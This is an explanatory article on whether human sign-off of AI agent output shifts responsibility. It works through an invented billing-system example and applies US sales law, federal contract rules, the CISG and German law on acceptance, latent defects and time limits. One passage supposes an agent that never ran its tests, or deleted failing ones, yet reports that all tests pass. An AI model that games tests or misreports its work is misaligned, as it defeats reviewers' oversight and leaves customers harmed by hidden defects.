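# When human sign-off on AI agent output should and should not shift responsibility

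## What does it mean to sign off an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases, with little direction along the way. No single definition is agreed, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator for companies that deploy agents, describes them as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence towards a goal that a user has set. Most agents are built around the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in addition to returning text, they can edit files, update customer records or make payments.

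Sign-off is the recorded approval that a person, the reviewer, gives to an agent's plan, action or finished work. Companies want the reviewer to catch mistakes, and they want to know who answers for the work if a mistake gets through. Sign-off on a two-page letter serves both purposes reasonably well, since the reviewer has read the whole thing. After an agent has worked alone for days, the record still names a reviewer, but that person may have had no realistic way to find the flaw. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in disputes over goods, buildings and public contracts, where a buyer inspects the work, accepts it and discovers the fault afterwards.

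### An invented example: the billing system

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions pays an outside vendor for a coding agent and has the agent rebuild the company's billing system. Over five days, the agent writes new code, moves the customer records across, writes and runs tests, and produces a test report. The tests pass. One of the company's engineers spends two hours reviewing the report and the code, then signs off, and the new system goes live. If the agent runs around the clock, the engineer spends an average of one minute reviewing each hour of its work.

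The system has two flaws. Flaw A is that invoices no longer carry the customer's purchase-order number. The agent's own test report lists this omission. Flaw B is that the system counts a refund twice if it is sent in one month and clears in the next. If the company sends $40 back to a customer's card on 31 March and the bank clears it on 2 April, the customer's account shows $80 returned, and the next invoice wrongly charges the customer $40. None of the tests includes a refund like that, so none of them fails. The error is discovered on day 100 after the signature, when at least three month-ends have passed and customers have paid too much.

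In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) sort delegated tasks by properties that include how long they run, how much work it takes to check the outcome and how far the effects can be undone. The billing job is difficult in all three respects. It runs for days. Anyone can see that the code produces invoices, but it is much harder to check that it will produce the right invoice for every customer in every month. The company can restore the old code in an afternoon, but that won't help customers who have already paid a wrong invoice.

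### Four things a person can approve

People use "sign-off" for at least four different acts, and the engineer in the example might have performed every one of them.

Before the work starts, a person can approve the agent's plan. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares what the makers of four coding agents document about human checks with providers' contract terms on responsibility. It reports that two of the agents, Cursor and Claude Code, offer a mode in which the agent changes nothing until a person has approved its plan. The agent waits for approval only if the user has chosen that mode. Approving a plan is also rather limited. An engineer who agrees that the agent should "replace the refunds module" has agreed to the aim and the approach, but does not yet know how the new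 module counts.

While the work is under way, a person can approve a single action, typically by answering a prompt before the agent runs a command or deletes something. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps. How much one approval covers varies a lot. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, as IMDA describes it, reading files needs no approval by default, and an approval to edit files lasts for the session. An approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) is permanent for that project or command, so it can cover actions the agent takes months later.

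A person can also sign off the finished work, which in software is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reads before they become part of the main code. GitHub, the largest platform for this, does not let its own agent approve or merge the pull requests it writes. The person who assigned the task cannot give the required approval either, so if a company requires approvals, a second person has to review the work.

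The last of the four is release, the decision to put the work in front of users. Release exposes outsiders to the work, and the person who approves it may be relying entirely on the earlier review. It is also the least well recorded of the four. Farrag and Saber divide the process into nine events, from task assignment to deployment, and found that the documentation for three of the four tools describes no lasting record of a deployment.

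For all four, the record shows only that an act took place. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval shows that someone with authority pressed the button, but not what that person understood. A user who clicks without reading passes the same check as one who reads every line. The documented fields for a submitted review in GitHub's audit log don't include what the approver assessed. Cursor sells a product that approves low-risk changes by itself, using a risk threshold that a person set once, and the platform stores the result as an ordinary approval. That is not sign-off, since no human approved the particular change, but someone reconstructing events a year later could easily mistake it for sign-off.

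### The parties

The maker is whoever supplies the work, which means the contractor in a building dispute and the company that builds or sells the agent in an AI case. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it usually employs the reviewer. A third party is someone harmed by work they had no part in making or approving. The overcharged customers are third parties, although their contract with the subscription company will matter when they ask for their money back.

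"Maker" is a simplification. IMDA divides the supply chain into the developer of the underlying model, the platform provider, the company that builds the agent and the suppliers of its tools. One organisation can have several of these roles. If the subscription company had built its own agent, it would be both maker and deployer, and it would have no outside vendor to complain to, except perhaps the supplier of the model. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, examines a similar chain for a medical diagnosis system and concludes that each company's duties are currently unclear.

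An AI agent cannot be legally responsible for its work. It has no legal personality, as the Law Commission explains, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The July 2026 final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms under English private law starts from the same premise, and the law firm Freshfields summarises the consequence as an allocation of responsibility among people and companies. This fits poorly with how people talk about delegation, which Tomašev and colleagues define as involving a transfer of responsibility and authority along with the task. A company can give an agent authority to change its billing code, in the sense of a password and permissions, but legal responsibility can fall only on a person or firm or, in what lawyers call a liability gap, on nobody. The Law Commission adds that such a gap need not be a defect in the law, because plenty of harms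 that humans cause leave no one liable either.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Much of the confusion about sign-off comes from using one word, "responsible", for three things.

One kind of responsibility is the duty under a contract to repair the work or refund the price. The vendor may owe this to the subscription company, depending on what it promised. Another is liability to the people harmed, here the customers who paid too much. They can rely on their own contracts with the company. In other cases, an injured stranger with no contract may have a claim in negligence, the law on harm caused by carelessness. Slaughter and May, another law firm, makes the same distinction in its account of the Taskforce's statement, saying that contracts often settle who carries the risk and that the harder cases arise where there is no contract. The remaining kind is blame inside an organisation, which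 can range from an awkward meeting to dismissal.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain their conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and attach consequences. The vendor explains itself to its customer, the company to the people it overcharged (and if necessary to a court), and the engineer to a manager. If one forum accepts an explanation, another may still reject it.

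In the billing example, suppose the vendor's contract makes the engineer's signature final, so that the vendor owes no repairs afterwards. The signature then moves the cost of fixing flaw B from the vendor to the company, but the customers, who signed nothing, are still owed their $40. The engineer normally doesn't have to pay them, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Suppose instead that the contract has no such clause and the company disciplines the engineer for overlooking flaw A. The engineer then takes the blame, while any duty of repair stays with the vendor. If the company instead decides that no one could have spotted flaw B and clears the engineer completely, that is fair to the engineer but doesn't change what the customers can claim.

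Two reports about Amazon illustrate how blame works inside a company. In February 2026 Amazon replied to a Financial Times report that had linked an outage to its coding agent, Kiro. The company attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. That may well be right, but it only identifies where the mistake lay among people and tools. Anything Amazon owed affected customers would depend on its contracts and the general law. The next month the Financial Times reported an internal email saying that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’*, for Fortune, that Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI and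 that none involved AI-written code. Such a rule would put a senior name on each of those changes. It might catch more errors, and it would change whom a manager calls first, but it would not affect any claim by a shopper who could not check out.

Better records can show who approved an AI agent's work, but they do not settle who is liable when it causes harm. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes permanent logs that tie each AI-generated classification to the human who authorised its use. It also concedes that if a developer approves a confident but misleading security report from an agent, liability for the later breach is hard to assign. Whether the developer, the employer or the agent's maker should pay depends on facts the log does not contain, above all whether the developer could have known the report was misleading.

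### Defects that inspection reveals and defects that it does not

Lawyers call a defect patent if a reasonable inspection would reveal it, and latent if it exists when the recipient accepts the work but a reasonable inspection would not reveal it. Statutes and contracts word the test differently, but the basic distinction is between a cracked window and a badly laid foundation under a finished floor.

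The test is whether a reasonable inspection would have found the flaw, regardless of what the actual reviewer did. Flaw A is therefore patent even if the engineer never opened the page that lists it. On the natural reading, Flaw B is latent, because it was in the code from the start and nothing in the report pointed to it. If the company had changed its refund policy on day 60 and the code had mishandled the new policy, that failure would be neither patent nor latent, because the work was sound when the engineer signed.

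The vendor could challenge the natural reading by arguing that month-ends are a notorious source of billing errors, that any competent reviewer would have tried a refund across one, and that two hours was far too little time to review five days of work. If a court agreed, flaw B would be patent and the company would be responsible for missing it. The company would reply that it bought an agent so that it wouldn't have to redo the job by hand. Most of the disagreement about sign-off is about what inspection it is reasonable to expect, which depends on the time, skill and access the reviewer had. For the billing case, we assume that a competent engineer doing a sensible review would have missed flaw B.

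It is harder to say what a sign-off means for agent work because so much of the evidence comes from software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows a single operator on one platform, separates outcomes the operator could inspect directly from those the operator could check only through software-generated evidence. The engineer can see that an invoice is missing a number, but can't tell by looking at a refund module whether it is right for every date. For that, the engineer has to trust tests, which in this case the agent wrote. Adding AI reviewers helps somewhat, but the operator in the case study could not treat their outputs as ground truth either. The reviewer's own confidence is also weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, people were often highly confident while missing silent defects. *AI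 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors.

### Why compare sign-off with the law of sales, and where the comparison strains

In law, acceptance is the act by which a recipient takes work as performance of a contract. The recipient's position is much like that of an engineer signing off an agent's work. The maker is usually better placed to know how the work was made, while the recipient has limited time to examine it, signs, and learns of the fault later. Judges and legislators have had to decide how long the recipient may take to inspect the work, which faults the recipient accepts by signing, and when the recipient may revoke acceptance. Rules for agent work should draw on those decisions.

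When the engineer signs off the agent's work, however, the approval is an internal decision, closer to a manager passing an employee's work than to a buyer accepting delivery, because the agent is not a seller. The vendor in the example sold access to an agent. It probably never saw the instructions for the billing system and never promised to deliver one. Contract terms reflect this. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's product pages describe an agent that writes code and opens pull requests, while the section on AI features in its terms of service refers only to "output", which the user must review, test and validate before use. Such wording doesn't identify a point at which the customer accepts a finished job, so the ordinary rules of acceptance have nothing to apply to.

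The comparison is also imperfect because much agent work is a service, and the best-developed acceptance rules concern goods. A seller of goods is typically responsible for their condition, while a service provider often promises only reasonable care and skill, so a careful provider may have kept its promise even if the result is flawed. A buyer can return a faulty machine, but it is less clear what returning five days of work on a live billing system would mean, particularly once invoices have gone out. Sales law also deals mostly with claims between buyer and seller, so it offers little to the overcharged customers.

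The law of acceptance would apply directly if the subscription company had hired a software contractor to deliver a new billing system and the contractor had used the agent to write it. The company's signature would then be acceptance in the ordinary legal sense, and the agent would be one of the contractor's tools. Whether the rules for goods or for services governed the job would still depend on the contract and the country. When the company runs the agent itself, those rules are an analogy, and each one has to be argued for before it can be applied.

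## Which defects does acceptance settle, and which does it leave open?

As a rough guide, acceptance settles defects that the recipient knew about or should have found, and leaves hidden ones open. Legal systems differ on how much the recipient loses, and on whether a recipient who carelessly missed a defect loses as much as one who knew about it.

In the billing example below, unless stated otherwise, a software contractor used the agent, so the engineer's signature is a legal acceptance and not just analogous to one.

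### Sales of goods in the United States

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, governs sales of goods in almost every US state. Courts have often applied it to packaged software. For custom-built systems, they tend to ask whether the customer was mainly buying a product or labour.

Under section 2-606, a buyer can accept goods by telling the seller that they conform, or that the buyer will keep them despite a defect. A buyer who fails to reject the goods in time also accepts them. In both cases the buyer must first have had a reasonable chance to inspect the goods, but need not have used it. A buyer can also accept by treating the goods as its own, so the company might accept the billing system just by sending invoices with it.

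Under section 2-607(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who accepts goods can no longer reject them. If the buyer knew of a defect at the time, it can't later revoke its acceptance because of that defect, unless it reasonably assumed that the seller would fix it. But acceptance "does not of itself impair any other remedy", so a buyer who complains in time can still claim damages, even for a defect it had noticed. The buyer must pay the contract price and prove the defect.

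Section 2-316(3)(b) is harsher, but it applies to examination before the contract is made. If a buyer examines the goods as fully as it wants, or refuses to examine them, it gets no implied warranty (a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale) against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. This fits a company that tries out a finished billing product before buying it, but not one that commissions a system and reviews it on delivery. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a trial period before subscribing.

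According to the Code's official comment, a buyer "refuses" to examine goods only if the seller has demanded an examination. Failing to look at goods that were available isn't enough. Terms of service that require customers to test all output come fairly close to such a demand, although customers agree to them before there is any output to test.

### The stricter rule in federal contracts

Acceptance matters more when the buyer is a US federal agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the standard inspection clause for larger fixed-price supply contracts, requires the contractor to run its own inspection system, keep records of every inspection, and offer for acceptance only supplies it has inspected and found to conform. The government may also inspect, but it has no duty to the contractor to do so. So before acceptance, the contractor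 can't excuse a defect by saying a government inspector missed it.

In US government contracts, acceptance is "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. If an exception applies, the government can demand a free repair or replacement, or a fair part of the price back. *The Magic Keys*, a study of these exceptions by Shea, a lawyer for the Army Corps of Engineers, counts breach of warranty as a fourth, even in supply contracts whose inspection clause doesn't mention it. Fraud requires an intent to deceive. Boards of contract appeals, which hear these disputes, have described a gross mistake amounting to fraud as a serious error combined with a contractor's misstatement that the government relied on, but without the intent to deceive.

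The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), which contains the US defence department's current purchasing rules on quality, shows what finality means in practice. If a defect that seems to be the contractor's fault turns up after acceptance, and no warranty or other contractual remedy remains, the contracting officer must ask the contractor to repair it for free, but the contractor can decline. The officer may also accept compensation if the contractor offers it.

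This clause would apply directly to the billing job only if the buyer were a federal agency and the contract were for supplies. For orders under the government's pre-negotiated schedule contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *8.406-2 Inspection and acceptance* makes acceptance of supplies conclusive, with the usual exceptions, but has no such rule for services. Acceptance may therefore be less final for a federal agency that buys an agent's labour as a service than for one that buys the finished software.

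The Federal Acquisition Regulation's general definitions use the usual test for a latent defect, that it "cannot be discovered by a reasonable inspection". *Part 46* (2026), the regulation's part on quality assurance, defines a patent defect as any other defect that exists at acceptance. There is no middle category, so whether a defect is latent or patent depends on what counts as a reasonable inspection.

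The government has been rewriting the whole regulation since 2025 but has so far kept the wording of both definitions. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 46, which the Department of War adopted on 1 February 2026, drops a section listing the contractor's responsibilities for quality. It still directs contracting officers to use clause 52.246-2, which imposes much the same duties by contract. In the unfinished formal rulemaking, the responsible council had issued eight of twelve proposed rules by late September 2026, and none yet covered Part 46, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

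### What boards have accepted as a reasonable inspection

The usual starting point is *Herley Industries*, a 1971 decision of the armed services' board of contract appeals. Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects*, a law firm's digest of the case law, quotes the elements. The government must show that the defect existed at final acceptance, that it was hidden "from knowledge as well as sight", and that reasonable care could not have revealed it. The board added that a defect isn't latent if an ordinary examination or test would readily reveal it, even if the test was skipped. In *Herley* the metal had the wrong composition, but the government had ready access to a laboratory that analysed metals, so the board held that the defect was patent.

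The result was different in *Jung Ah Industrial* (1978), although a test was available there too. The government had bought wall panelling that was supposed to be treated against fire, but never sent a sample to the testing facility. The contractor had stated on the invoice, and repeated orally, that the panelling met the requirement. The board decided that the government had reasonably relied on these statements and that the defect was latent.

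In *Kaminer Construction* (1973), 16 of a structure's 11,967 bolts were undersized. The contract specified a torque-wrench inspection, which would have exposed any one of them. The board nevertheless found that a visual inspection was reasonable, which made the defect latent, and the court upheld the finding. This is hard to reconcile with decisions that treated a defect as patent because a test named in the contract would have found it.

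*Kaminer* is easier to understand given how unlikely sampling was to reveal the defect. A random sample of 100 bolts would have had about one chance in eight of including a bad bolt, and an inspector would have had to test roughly 2,000 to reach a 95% chance. By contrast, in *Cross Aero* (1971), the government received 385 pins of the wrong dimensions. The board called the defect patent because the government could have found it by measuring either a random sample or every pin.

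Cohen Seglias also reports decisions that depended on the contractor's experience. In *Triple "A" Machine Shop*, one hour of government inspection a day was enough because the work wasn't difficult for such an experienced contractor. In *T.M. Industries*, the contractor had never made the items before, and the board thought a reasonable inspection should have included testing the first unit or thoroughly inspecting the finished ones. This suggests a reviewer should inspect the work more closely when an agent takes on an unfamiliar kind of task, however well it has done on others.

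### What each side knew

The UN sales convention, known as the CISG, covers sales of goods between businesses in different countries, though whether it covers software is disputed. Under Article 35(3), the seller is not liable for a defect if the buyer "knew or could not have been unaware" of it when making the contract. This test is narrower than whether the buyer should have found the defect, since it is aimed at defects that were almost impossible to miss. It applies only to the quality standards that the convention itself supplies, such as fitness for ordinary use, and not to features the contract expressly requires.

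Article 40 applies nearly the same words to the seller. After delivery, the buyer must normally examine the goods and promptly report defects or lose its rights. But the seller can't rely on the buyer's failure to do this if the seller knew, or could not have been unaware, of the facts behind the defect and did not disclose them.

German law is easier on a careless recipient. Section 640 of the Civil Code covers contracts for work, in which the contractor promises a result, and German courts often treat a commission to write software as such a contract. Customers who accept work they know is defective lose the rights to repair, price reduction and withdrawal for that defect unless they reserve those rights at the time. They keep any claim to damages. The rule applies only to defects the customer actually knows about, so a customer who signs without looking loses none of these rights under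 it. Silence can also count as acceptance if the contractor sets a reasonable deadline and the customer names no defect before it expires, but the rule on known defects doesn't apply to acceptance by silence.

Section 639 prevents contractors from relying on a clause that limits their liability if they fraudulently concealed the defect or guaranteed the quality in question. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also addressed contractors who didn't know of a defect because nobody on their side was checking. It held that a contractor who divides the work among many people must organise it so that someone can tell whether the result is sound. If the contractor fails to do so, and proper organisation would have revealed the defect, the longer time limit for fraudulent concealment applies. This reasoning extends naturally to a contractor who hands over an agent's work without checking it,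 but only by analogy until a court rules on the point.

All of these rules give some weight to what the recipient knew, and nearly all count the maker's knowledge, concealment or assurances against the maker. They differ most in how they treat a recipient who should have found the defect but didn't. A federal supply contract treats that recipient like one who knew about it. Under German law the recipient loses no rights by signing, and under the Uniform Commercial Code it keeps at least its claim for damages.

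### Flaws A and B under three of the rules

Flaw A is the missing purchase-order number, which the agent's test report lists. Flaw B is the double-counted refund, which no test covered. The table shows what the company could still claim from the contractor if the contract required both features, the company complains in time, and flaw B is latent.

| Rule | Flaw A, page unread | Flaw A, page read before signing | Flaw B |
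|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | Damages; revocation unlikely | Damages; no revocation unless the company reasonably expected a repair | Damages; revocation possible |
| Clause 52.246-2 | Nothing | Nothing | Repair, or part of the price back |
| German section 640 | Repair, price reduction or damages | Damages only, unless the company reserved its rights | Repair, price reduction or damages |

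Under the federal clause, not having opened the page doesn't help the engineer with flaw A. In *Royson Engineering* (1973), a contractor supplied steel with less carbon than the contract required. The board held that the defect was patent because checking the certifications would have revealed it. A line in the agent's test report serves the same purpose as those certifications.

An engineer who does read the page can avoid the problem. Part 46 provides for conditional acceptance, in which the government takes work that doesn't conform and the contractor must correct it by a set date. In Germany, a sentence reserving the company's rights would have a similar effect. Most approval buttons don't let the engineer add a condition or a reservation.

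The listing also helps the contractor under Article 40, because the contractor can say it disclosed the omission. That argument gets weaker as the report gets longer. An agent can easily produce thousands of lines of log, and a maker who could disclose a defect by burying it there would have little reason to point it out. It seems better to count a defect as disclosed only if a reasonably careful reviewer would find it.

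For flaw B, the company has to show that the defect existed when it signed. Because this is software, it can run the March refund through the version it accepted and confirm that the account shows $80. Showing the same for a metal part can take an expert and a long argument about wear.

### Is "all tests pass" an assurance?

An assurance can be a promise, which puts whoever gave it in breach if it is false. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's statement of fact about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A report that arrives long after the contract may come too late for that. An assurance can also make it reasonable for the recipient to inspect less, as in *Jung Ah*, so that a defect that might have been patent becomes latent.

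If the contractor hands over the agent's report as its own, "all tests pass" is the contractor's statement. The recipient can argue that it was entitled to rely on the report and skip the tests the agent had supposedly run. If the agent never ran them, or deleted the ones that failed, the case is close to *Jung Ah*. The false report might also count as a gross mistake amounting to fraud, since that exception doesn't require intent to deceive. Article 40 may help the recipient too, because a contractor that holds the agent's logs will have trouble arguing that it could not have known what they contained.

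Flaw B is harder because the report is true. In *Jung Ah* the contractor said that the panelling met the requirement, whereas the agent reported only that the system passed the tests the agent had chosen to write. The Department of War treats these as separate claims. When it lets a contractor release a shipment without a government signature, a named official of the contractor must sign a statement that the supplies passed all tests "required by the contract" and, separately, that they conform to the quality the contract calls for. The contractor also needs a record of satisfactory quality, and the department must withdraw the permission if the contractor no longer maintains that record.

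An agent's test report usually contains neither statement. A reviewer can therefore be justified in not repeating the listed tests, but not in assuming that the list was complete. If the company wants more assurance, it can write the required tests into the contract or have a person at the contractor sign a statement that the system meets the specification.

Even this much is uncertain when the company runs the agent itself. The vendor never saw the report, and it probably tells customers in its terms to verify all output. The company could reply that the vendor designed the agent to produce such reports and uses them as a selling point. None of the decisions described here involved a seller whose product generated its own certificate.

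### Whose inspection counts?

The boards have rejected the standard a vendor would prefer, which asks what an expert with unlimited time could have found. Almost no defect would be latent under that standard, since someone who read every line and tried every input would eventually find flaw B. The boards did not expect the government to check 11,967 bolts with a torque wrench. In *Keco Industries* (1971), they also did not expect it to find a defect in sealed clutches that often appeared only after the required 500 hours of service life, because running the clutches that long would have used them up.

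The opposite standard, what this particular reviewer could have found, doesn't work either, because a company could then make any defect latent by giving the review to a rushed trainee. Under *Herley*, that wouldn't work, since an untried test counts against the recipient if it was ordinary and available. A mistaken belief that no inspection is needed doesn't help the recipient much either. In *Metalstand* (1977), the government wrongly thought an agreement with the contractor made its own inspection unnecessary, and the board still applied the normal test.

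According to Cohen Seglias, the boards first ask what inspection would have revealed the defect, and then whether it was reasonable to expect the government to carry it out, given the cost, the difficulty, the available facilities and the importance of the item. The official comment to section 2-316 applies a similar test to examinations before a sale, based on the buyer's skill and the normal way of examining such goods. It holds a professional to what a professional in the field ought to notice.

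For the billing system, the standard is the review a competent company would give software its revenue depends on, in the time it would sensibly spend rather than the two hours the engineer had. If two hours was too little, the company, rather than the contractor, bears the consequences. But the lack of time is a good reason not to blame the engineer, who may not have chosen the schedule.

By this standard, flaw B is a closer case than it first appears. A single test refund would have exposed it in minutes. With very little computing, a script could also test a refund sent on every day of the year with every clearing delay from zero to ten days, about 4,000 cases. There is no similar shortcut for inspecting bolts. But somebody would first have to think of varying the clearing date, out of countless things a reviewer might vary. If the contractor can prove that billing reviewers normally check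 month-ends, the company gets nothing under the federal clause.

The buyer's specification also affects which defects acceptance settles. In *Geranco Manufacturing* (1968), the government had bought 456 steam cleaners and specified the properties of their materials. The board held that a corroding pump was a patent defect, partly because a buyer who specifies such properties presumably has some way to check them. By the same reasoning, a company that writes "count each refund once, whenever it clears" into its contract gets a clearer promise from the contractor but also takes on more of a duty to test whether the work fulfills it. This is slightly perverse because it rewards vague specifications.

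Part 46 partly answers this by describing complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item". The parties therefore have to establish conformity step by step, through tests and controls during production. A billing system is such an item, so a maker that gives the recipient only the finished code and a summary has a weak case that a final inspection should have revealed every defect.

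The standard will probably also change as checking gets cheaper. The government lost *Herley* because a suitable laboratory was available and it didn't use it. If a company can have a second AI system search the code for a few dollars, a maker will argue that the company should have done so, just as the government should have used the laboratory. That argument is fair where such tools reliably find the kind of flaw in question. Where they find only some flaws and raise many false alarms, a company that ran one and saw nothing has a decent claim that it inspected reasonably, and a stronger one than a company that didn't run one.

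## How long can acceptance be undone, and how?

A company usually has a claim against the contractor for a latent defect, but it can lose that claim by waiting too long. There are three time limits, which people easily confuse because all three concern how long the company has to complain. The first is the time it has to inspect the work and reject it. The second applies after acceptance and limits how long the company has to report a defect once it has found the defect or should have. The third is an outer limit, after which the company cannot claim even for a defect that nobody could have noticed.

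The billing example again assumes that a contractor delivered the system and that sales law covers it. If the company ran the agent itself, the rules apply only by analogy.

### Inspecting and rejecting

Section 2-513 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer inspect goods at any reasonable place and time before paying for or accepting them. The buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost if the goods don't conform and are rejected. To reject goods under section 2-602, the buyer must do so within a reasonable time after delivery and promptly tell the seller. Neither section sets a deadline in days.

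Article 38 of the UN sales convention (CISG) is more demanding as written, since it requires the buyer to examine the goods within as short a period as is practicable. But according to the case law digest from UNCITRAL, the UN body responsible for the convention, a buyer who examines the goods badly can still keep its rights if it gives notice in time. In another case, a buyer lost its rights by giving notice late, even though a proper examination might not have found the defect.

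German law is stricter if both parties are merchants. Section 377 of the Commercial Code (text published by the legal database juris) requires the buyer to examine the goods without undue delay after delivery and report any defect just as quickly. Otherwise the goods count as approved, except for defects that the examination could not have revealed. In *The obligation to complain under Section 377 of the German Commercial Code* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Beiten puts the time for a first spot check at one working day, but at several days for technically complex products, or about a week in exceptional cases.

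This matters for flaw A (the missing purchase-order number), which the agent's test report lists. Under section 640 of the Civil Code, a customer who signs without reading the report keeps its rights. If section 377 also applies, the same customer could lose them within a week or so.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied section 377 to software in a 1993 decision that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces. A dealer had installed a program adapted to a customer's needs. On 15 May 1987 the customer signed that it had received the software in working order, but added by hand that the manuals were missing. It complained in writing the following February. The appeal court thought that was too late, but the Federal Court disagreed. Delivery was incomplete until the customer had the manual, so the time for complaining had not begun. The court left open whether the contract was a sale or a contract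 for work, since section 377 applied either way. It did not have to decide whether the section would also apply to a system written from scratch.

For agent work, the equivalent of the manual might be the documentation or the test report. If the contract required the contractor to provide these, a company that signs before receiving them could argue that its time to inspect hasn't started. The company would be safer noting on the sign-off that they are missing, as the German customer did.

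### Reporting a defect after acceptance

Once the buyer has accepted, section 2-607(3)(a) of the Uniform Commercial Code requires it to notify the seller within a reasonable time after it "discovers or should have discovered any breach". A buyer who doesn't is "barred from any remedy", including damages.

The penalty is severe, but the notice is easy to give. According to the official comment, which the Hawaii State Legislature reprints with its own version of the section, the buyer only has to make clear that there is still a problem and that the seller should watch it. The buyer needn't list every objection or threaten to sue. The comment judges a business's timing by commercial standards and gives consumers longer, because the rule is meant to defeat commercial bad faith, not to penalize honest buyers. For flaw B, the double-counted refund, a two-line email saying that some invoices are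 wrong would probably be enough.

The same email might not work under the CISG. Article 39(1) also gives the buyer a reasonable time after it discovered the defect, or ought to have, but the notice must specify what is wrong. The company should therefore describe the refunds that cause the error. Under Article 44, a buyer with a reasonable excuse for failing to give proper notice can still reduce the price or claim damages, though not for lost profit.

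Under section 377, a buyer who discovers a hidden defect must also report it without undue delay, but sending the notice in time is enough. A seller who fraudulently concealed the defect can't rely on the buyer's delay.

In an older German case, a software company received a computer and two programming tools on 30 August 1984 and complained by telex on 5 November, 67 days later. Haufe reports that the appeal court in Nuremberg still considered the complaint prompt. An expert had explained that some of the faults appeared only after a program had been running for a long time, so even thorough testing would not have revealed all of them. There was also evidence that the buyer had been complaining by telephone since September. In 1987 the Federal Court sent back only the part of the case about the price of the hardware.

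### The outer limit

Under section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer has four years to sue. The period normally starts when the seller tenders delivery, whether or not the buyer knows about the defect. The contract can shorten it to as little as one year but can't extend it. The official comment, also from the Hawaii State Legislature, explains that businesses normally keep records for at least four years.

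If a warranty explicitly covers future performance and the buyer has to wait for that performance to discover the breach, the four years run instead from when the buyer discovers the breach or should have. A contractor's promise that the system will bill correctly until the end of 2029 is probably such a warranty, but a promise that it bills correctly on delivery is not.

Under Article 39(2) of the CISG, the buyer has two years from actually receiving the goods to give notice, unless that limit is inconsistent with a contractual guarantee period. *A Time-Limit Running Wild* (Schroeter, 2015) explains that the convention has no limitation periods for suing, so national law supplies them. The Commercial Division Blog describes a case in which a US court applied the Code's four-year limitation period to a sale under the convention.

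Claims over building defects often face a separate limit called a statute of repose, which bars them a fixed number of years after completion, even if the owner could not have found the defect by then. California, for example, generally allows four years after substantial completion for patent (visible) defects and ten for latent (hidden) ones. Sales law has no similar longer period for latent defects, although a flaw in a billing system can stay hidden as long as one in a building.

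### When silence counts as approval

Many software contracts replace the "reasonable time" for rejecting work with a fixed period. Under a deemed-acceptance clause, the customer accepts the work unless it reports defects in writing within a set number of days. Suppose the billing contract gives the company 14 days. If the engineer is on holiday and nobody else looks at the system, the company accepts it on day 14 even though nobody approved it.

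A deemed-acceptance clause by itself changes less than it seems to, because the Uniform Commercial Code already treats a failure to reject in time as acceptance and lets the parties set a time limit unless it is manifestly unreasonable. A company that accepts by silence can still report a latent defect later and claim damages. The clause is much more dangerous if the contract also makes acceptance final, or limits the remedy to a 30-day warranty that starts on the date of deemed acceptance.

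Courts do not enforce every short deadline. A German standard software contract, known as BVB-Überlassung, let the customer test the programs for an agreed time. If the customer then considered them unsuitable, its only right was to withdraw within two weeks of the end of the test. The clause did not explicitly treat silence as approval, but a customer who missed the deadline lost the only right the clause gave it. In 1997 the Federal Court held the clause invalid under the statute on unfair standard terms, according to the headnote published by Haufe. The ruling is less encouraging for customers than it sounds, because public purchasers had drafted the terms and the statute protects the party that did not draft them.

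### Revoking acceptance

A buyer who has accepted goods can no longer reject them, but can sometimes revoke its acceptance and return them. Under section 2-608 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the defect must substantially impair the value of the goods to that buyer. If the buyer didn't know about the defect, it must have accepted the goods because the defect was hard to discover or because of the seller's assurances. The buyer must revoke within a reasonable time after it discovered the problem or should have, and before the goods change substantially for any reason other than their own defects. Revocation takes effect only when the buyer notifies the seller.

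*Kesner v. Lancaster*, decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia in 1989, shows how these conditions work together. In September 1985 Donald Kesner went to see a used tractor-loader James Lancaster had advertised. It was freshly painted and the engine ran well. Lancaster said it was in fine shape, but discouraged Kesner from operating it because the attachments would have to be changed. On 16 September Kesner paid $9,000 and took it away. The next day it stopped within minutes of starting work. Kesner removed the seats and floorboards and found rusted and stripped bolts. Further investigation revealed a cracked frame that someone had welded together. Kesner telephoned Lancaster to ask for the money back, and eventually sued.

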